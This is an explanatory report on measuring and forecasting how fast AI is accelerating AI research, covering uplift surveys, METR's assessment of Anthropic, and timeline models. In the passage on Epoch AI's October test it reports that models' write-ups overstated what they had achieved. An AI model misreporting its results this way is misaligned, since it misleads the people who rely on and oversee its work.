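| New methods without human explanations | AI works much worse with methods it invented than with equally difficult ones that people have written about |
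| Tasks AI can't do | Finished work piles up in front of the same few human steps |
| Exceptional people | Major advances keep coming from the same few researchers, even at companies with abundant AI labour |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute determines how spending on experiments shifts when labour gets cheaper. Companies spend a larger share of their budget on compute if labour can't easily replace it, and a larger share on labour if it can.

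Some of these tests are difficult even for companies with the right records. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the comparison for methods that need scale but leaves it for future work, because it requires frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones, but testing one at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

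## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish some of the records needed to tell whether AI is speeding up their research, and outside researchers have added surveys, trials and tests. The estimates range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because some measure how much faster a person works, usually called uplift, while others measure how much faster a company's models improve. Forecasters have to know which of the two a figure describes, because a large uplift for each worker can coincide with a small change in the pace of progress.

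### Surveys and trials of workers

The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask people. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant thought AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. METR had expected a higher figure for speed than for value. A person who makes a chart in one hour instead of three has tripled their speed, but the gain is worth little if they would otherwise have skipped the chart.

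METR also used the same wording to ask about different dates. Looking back, participants put the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025. They put it at 2 times for March 2026 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR had some tentative reasons to think these answers were too high.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. They put the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at fourfold, and informal reports now put the uplift from the company's internal models at about twelvefold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It isn't obvious what such numbers mean. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests one strict reading. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be willing to give up all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work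 four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

METR has criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". But Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so the criticism is a reason to distrust such surveys whether they suggest high or low uplift, and doesn't show that the true uplift is smaller than staff think.

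A controlled trial, unlike a survey, can compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. In early 2025 METR gave experienced software developers real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster, which is the best reason to be careful with the surveys.

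That trial is now old, and repeating it has proved difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that the raw results of a later round showed some sign of a speed-up, but considered them very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers were also running several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier. The trials also measured ordinary software development, and nobody has published a similar trial of AI researchers at a leading company.

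### Usage, spending and the share of work

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but most of them measure activity rather than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had from 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

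Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much of the eightfold increase in code is a real uplift in research output. He found that if each line of code is as good as it used to be, all the standard economic models he tried give more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. As a simple example, suppose coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work and the rest of the work stays the same. In the kind of formula economists use to combine inputs, eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If the extra code is also worse or wordier than before, the uplift is smaller.

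Spending shows how much a company thinks its agents are worth. According to Patel, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the heaviest 10 per cent of AI users among its researchers had increased their agent use from about $1,000 a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year for each of these researchers, as much as a very well-paid engineer earns, so OpenAI presumably expects a lot in return. But it runs the agents on its own chips, so it gives up other uses of those chips, such as serving customers or running experiments, rather than paying that sum. The figure also covers only the heaviest users, and a sevenfold rise in use could bring a much smaller rise in results.

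Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. By August 2026, Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of that research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these numbers.

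If AI does that 26 per cent without taking up staff time, and people move to the other 74 per cent, the same staff can do roughly 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people still lead. It could be smaller if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic's figure is most useful for showing the trend, which is very steep.

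### Tests of AI on research problems

Outsiders can also give models research problems and measure their progress. Models do best on problems with a clear score. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026.

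Inventing a new method is harder. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

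The models' write-ups also overstated what the models had achieved. A company that relied on such reports would think its automated research was going better than it was, so it would need people to check the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the gap between the agents' engineering and their research judgement fits the other evidence, including the contrast between the 52-fold speed-up of training code and the 15 per cent on a new method.

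Test scores can make even the engineering look better than it is. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in a standard programming benchmark. In November 2026, Epoch AI researchers tried six models on tasks from their own jobs, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. None of the models met the standard the researchers would expect of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

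These results are evidence against the view that AI can already replace researchers, but much weaker evidence against a large speedup, because in all of these tests the model worked without a person to choose the idea, notice a mistake or discard a bad result. At a company, a researcher does those things and leaves the engineering to the agents, so an agent that fails every test of independent research could still save its user most of the working week.

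### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, examines whether the models themselves are improving faster, which is what forecasters most want to know. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

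They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

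Adding the latest internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones because it knew the day each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) thinks the internal models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. With public models alone, one could still argue for that explanation.

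The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analysis choices. It can change a lot depending on when the old trend is assumed to end. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, gives growth ratios for Anthropic of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on that date.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the rise since then look steeper than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons between them less reliable. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the difference between the two ratios matters a lot for extrapolation.

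Benchmarks have also become a worse measure, because Anthropic's best models are getting close to full marks on more and more of them. Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, doesn't have this problem. OpenAI published the trend in its loss in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. But loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses whatever models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

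### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is the cause. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies developed reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. AI agents did little research then, so a new way of training can evidently almost double the pace by itself.

METR therefore looked for other explanations. It is confident that the cause was not a faster increase in Anthropic's training compute, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested as a possible explanation for Mythos Preview. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

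The interviews suggest that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, as METR disclosed. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the answer wouldn't have been obvious even without the redactions.

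There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also published criticism of Anthropic alongside the assessment. However, METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

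Part of that criticism was about how close Anthropic had come to one of its own thresholds. Under its safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. The unredacted version, which METR could read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa reports that METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

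METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

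METR's result surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From faster workers to faster progress

If AI doubles the pace at which models improve, it must speed up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra works backwards from a doubling:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Compute hasn't grown any faster, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
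2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the pace then requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift needed today is higher than it was when the acceleration began. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

Cotra guesses that research labour would have to speed up tenfold to double overall progress. She stresses that this means researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

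The same steps convert METR's ratios into an uplift. The table omits the third step and assumes that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, that methods previously supplied half of all progress, and that labour and experiments matter equally.

| METR's ratio | Pace of model improvement due to AI | Pace of finding better methods | Researchers' uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
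| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |

For the main estimate, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.72. This agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. Because methods are only half of progress, the extra 0.72 is doubled to 1.44, which gives a multiplier of 2.44. Squaring that gives an uplift of about six.

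The last column is the least certain. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, as their share of research spending suggests, the pace of discovery rises with the cube root of labour, and the main estimate requires an uplift of almost 15. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, discovery could never go more than twice as fast, and the main estimate would be impossible. METR's result, if correct, is therefore some evidence against such a tight limit.

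The calculation can also start from the uplift that workers report. An uplift of two, the figure METR's survey participants gave for March 2026, makes discovery 1.4 times as fast and model improvement 1.2 times as fast, which is in the middle of the range Greenblatt expected. The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report would make models improve about 2.2 times as fast. So the surveys and METR's assessment conflict less than they appear to. A worker can honestly report an uplift of two at a company whose models are improving only slightly faster, and Anthropic's staff could be overestimating their uplift by a factor of two without contradicting METR's main estimate.

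### Comparing the results with Shulman's marker

Shulman's early marker is a 50 to 100 per cent boost to researchers' productivity, or an uplift of 1.5 to 2 on the table's scale. Most estimates for Anthropic are now above that marker. METR's main estimate implies an uplift of about six, and even the ratio for all developers implies 2.7. Only the lowest of METR's analyses falls short of the marker.

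This conclusion doesn't depend much on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused a fifth of it instead of four-fifths, the main estimate would still imply an uplift of about 1.85, which is within Shulman's range. Anthropic would fall below the marker only if models were hardly improving faster than before, if almost all of the acceleration had some other cause, or if labour mattered much more than experiments.

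The case is weaker for other companies. OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI, but nobody has studied its data the way METR studied Anthropic's. The developers in METR's trials and the people in its survey mostly had access only to public models, whereas Anthropic's staff use new models before release and with far more computing power.

Passing the marker also doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating. At twice the old pace, research gets harder twice as fast. Suppose a company's research staff had been growing 2.4-fold a year, as staff at the leading companies have since late 2022, and that this was just enough to keep progress steady. To hold double the pace, total research effort has to grow by 2.4 squared, or almost sixfold, each year. If hiring continues as before, the uplift from AI must itself grow 2.4-fold a year to hold the new pace, and faster than that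 for progress to accelerate. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from fourfold to twelvefold within 2026, which would be more than enough. Participants in METR's survey expect theirs to rise from 2 to 2.5 in a year, which would be too slow.

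## Combining the steps into a date

The steps of a compute-based forecast affect one another. Better algorithms bring automated research closer, which would then speed up the search for further improvements. Investors may also pay for larger training runs when progress is fast. Forecasters therefore simulate the steps together many times, with different inputs, to get a range of dates.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

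Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a simulation of this kind and credited Shulman with many of its core ideas. The simulation uses Cotra's probability distribution for the compute needed to train human-level AI and adds a second quantity, the gap between partial and full automation. The gap starts when AI could readily take over 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and ends when it could readily take over all of them. "Readily" means companies would profit from the switch and could make it within a year.

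Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as 20 per cent automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He then estimated how long AI would take to cross the gap:

1. Without any help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. It slows to 0.4 once companies can't devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years.
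2. The full simulation includes more obstacles to human-led progress, which lengthen the crossing to about 12 years.
3. AI then takes over a growing share of the tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. This shortens the crossing to about five years.
4. When the inputs vary across their plausible ranges, the median is about three years. A tenth of the simulations take less than ten months, and another tenth take more than 12 years.

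The third step more than halves the time, so the answer depends heavily on how much partial automation helps, and in 2023 there was almost no evidence about that. The fourth step shortens the time partly because the gap can't be larger than the remaining distance. If human-level AI needs only three orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, the gap is at most three. In this model, takeoff therefore tends to be fast if human-level AI arrives early.

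Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than the median from Cotra's method with the same training requirement. Davidson allowed for higher spending, help from AI, and the possibility that companies might automate work sooner by running weaker systems on enormous amounts of compute. The often-quoted date of 2040 comes from using his preferred value for each input. Crox's updated version gives about 2030, although correcting the growth rates alone brings the date forward only to 2034.

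Davidson's model leaves out data and most of the delays in training and deploying AI. When he adjusted for its limitations by judgement, his median for crossing the gap stayed at three years, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 20 years.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's simulation, which also combines training compute with better software. But the project thought that by 2025 test results were a better guide to the compute requirement than the human brain. It extended METR's task time horizon to the length it thought an Automated Coder would need, then calculated how much effective compute that would take.

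The simulation has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. Growth in compute and staff may slow during this stage, while help from AI speeds up research.
2. AI acquires research taste. An Automated Coder can set up experiments quickly but may choose them badly. The time until AI matches the best human researchers depends on how good its taste already is, how fast that taste improves and how much the supply of compute for experiments holds research back.
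3. AI improves itself. Better coding now adds little, because experiments compete for the same chips. Progress keeps accelerating on those chips only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find.

The condition in the third stage resembles the requirement that r exceed one, but it concerns the quality of the researchers' choices instead of the number of researchers, and it is harder to measure. Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its date for automated coding, and the group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

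When the group replaced its earlier model with this one, its forecast for automated coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the new model projected that AI would speed up research less before full automation. New evidence about AI contributed less to the change. Lifland then set his own median at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

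### From time horizons to uplift

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues said they were relying less on task time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from tasks that take people three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80 per cent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

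The second reason is that people disagree about the shape of the trend. Going from one-day tasks to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings. If each doubling takes four months, they take 32 months in total. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they take 23 months. It is hard to tell from the data so far which pattern is right.

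Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, has a clearer finishing line. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of one means that AI adds nothing. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the calculation goes like this:

1. Uplift in August 2026 is 2, so AI's contribution is 1.
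2. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a contribution of 19.
3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain. METR's repeated trial of software developers gave raw estimates of 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

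| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it. Kokotajlo based his partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another released about seven months later. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, grew from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. He lengthened this because the later model was unusually good for its date and because researchers he respects thought the true pace was slower.

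If staff exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor every time, the doubling time stays the same. But the two surveys aren't closely comparable. The first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second, from a later survey, is a different kind of average. Subtracting 1 also magnifies small errors in the early figure. If that figure had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. If it had been 1.1, the doubling time would be 1.4 months.

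METR's survey implies much slower growth. Participants gave values of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 for March 2027, which imply a doubling time of about seven months over the first year and 20 months over the second. At 20 months per doubling, the same calculation gives an Automated Coder in late 2033. The comparison is loose because METR asked participants about the value of all their work rather than their coding speed, but it shows how much the date depends on whose estimates a forecaster uses.

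In the full model, the doubling time can shrink as AI takes over more coding tasks, and the growth of compute and staff can change. The model also includes a third method, based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group extends this relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company with an Automated Coder.

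All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they use the same projection of effective compute and the same few people guessed the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own inputs.

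### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was their most likely year when they published it in April 2025, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median at the time was 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. The group's later medians for the Automated Coder first moved back and then came forward:

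| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons and the success of coding agents. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project, moved its date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments.

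The August forecasts carry very different amounts of uncertainty, which the medians alone do not show. Kokotajlo put the middle 80 per cent of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, whose median was January 2029, had a range of January 2027 to January 2050. They agreed fairly well on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive and disagreed mostly about how long it might take if current methods fell short.

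The group also compares events with its 2025 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent by July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them.

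A forecaster can turn such a grade into a date by dividing the scenario's timing by the pace. An event 20 months after publication in the scenario would take about 27 months at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and 33 months at 60 per cent. On Kokotajlo's figures, these rates put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and early 2028 respectively. The calculation assumes that real progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even as the scenario speeds up because AI takes over research. If AI speeds up research less than it does in the scenario, events will fall further behind.

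The scenario also made errors that a single percentage can't capture. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened, and that the public would pay more attention to AI, though survey data showed no increase.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The group changed its dates again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the assessment that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had shown less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. All the members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029. The members also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

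They estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
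| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method starts with all the simulated futures and discards those that don't match METR's result. The group got later dates when it also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because many of the remaining simulations had been accelerating more slowly.

Filtering a model's simulations this way is risky when the observation lies so far outside the model's predictions. The surviving simulations have unusually fast inputs and go on to predict unusually fast progress. If the model was wrong about something else, such as how compute for experiments affects progress, these simulations may match the November observation for the wrong reason. The group looked for the source of its error but reached no firm conclusion. Most of the other methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't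 protect against a mistake in that data.

Cotra reached an even shorter conditional forecast from the same assessment. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An example shows how much work the condition does. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace:

- If the pace stays there, the next 12 months bring two years of progress at the old rate.
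- If the pace doubles over the year, they bring almost three years of progress.
- If it doubles every four months, they bring almost seven.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and the uplift behind it very uncertain. She also hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR measured a faster pace over about a year, which is too short to show whether the pace itself will keep doubling.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became more doubtful. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that experiment compute at twice its trend level would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI.

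He also finds the uplift implausibly large. In the model he used, AI that makes each researcher seven times as fast would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff, or 30 per cent of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3. That understates the total uplift because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but it is still far below seven.

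Tadepalli points out that even if METR is right, its result concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI research will be automated sooner, but expect the delay to come afterwards, for instance in gathering data about other kinds of work. Faster progress at Anthropic is not evidence against this later delay. The objection is strong against the group's estimate of 35 to 65 per cent for expert-level AI, but much weaker against its date for automated research.

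Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027, and thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He had changed his mind over the previous three months, partly because he was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

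He expects a machine that goes through long lists of possibilities one by one to be even more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mainly want methods that work.

The comparison is weakest on how much computing power it takes to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may need a large share of its chips for weeks to find out whether a training method works at full scale. AI could therefore make far more attempts at a theorem than at a training method. In Epoch AI's October test, models that didn't already know the human-designed training method achieved at most 15 per cent of its gain. Patel's argument supports a date within a few years better than one within a few months.

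Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between the two camps. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Shulman's latest public estimate appears to be from June 2023, when he put about half of his probability on the following decade.

### Expert panels

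Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Both dates assume that AI will reach this level this century.

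The panel's milestone is much broader than automated AI research. An AI could run a laboratory's experiments and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, and a single such occupation would delay the panel's date. But the definition probably explains only part of the difference. In August, Kokotajlo expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in two and a half years. Tripling that wait, the top of Cotra's range for such changes in definition, would move the date only to early 2034. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve or how well its skills will carry over to other work.

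The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and superforecasters have recently been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters' record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though a group can misjudge test scores over 18 months and still be right that some occupations will take decades.

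### Checks for a forecast date

The first thing to check in a forecast is its milestone. Kokotajlo's August forecast and the group's November forecast were both for 2027, but the first was for automated coding and the second was for the automation of all AI research, which comes a full stage later in the model. The change between the two forecasts was therefore large, even though the year was the same.

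It also helps to check the source of the input that most affects the date. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, that input was the rate of algorithmic progress, and its value came mainly from one study of image classifiers. In the simple uplift model, it is the doubling time, which comes from a few staff surveys and the forecaster's judgement. If a plausible change in that input moves the date by years, the evidence does not justify a forecast to the nearest month.

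Recent progress already includes some help from AI, so a forecaster can easily count that help twice without noticing. Suppose models gain 15 ECI points a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude, with AI's help supplying 0.2 of that. Each order of magnitude is then worth 12.5 points. A forecaster who overlooks AI's help will divide 15 by 1 instead of 1.2 and get 15 points per order of magnitude. If they then multiply by the full growth of 1.2, they will predict 18 points a year, which is a fifth too fast. The AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in its August update.

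Finally, a forecast may assume that nobody chooses to slow down. The AI Futures Project makes this assumption, which is already slightly out of date because Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a stronger measure, limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' compute from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.
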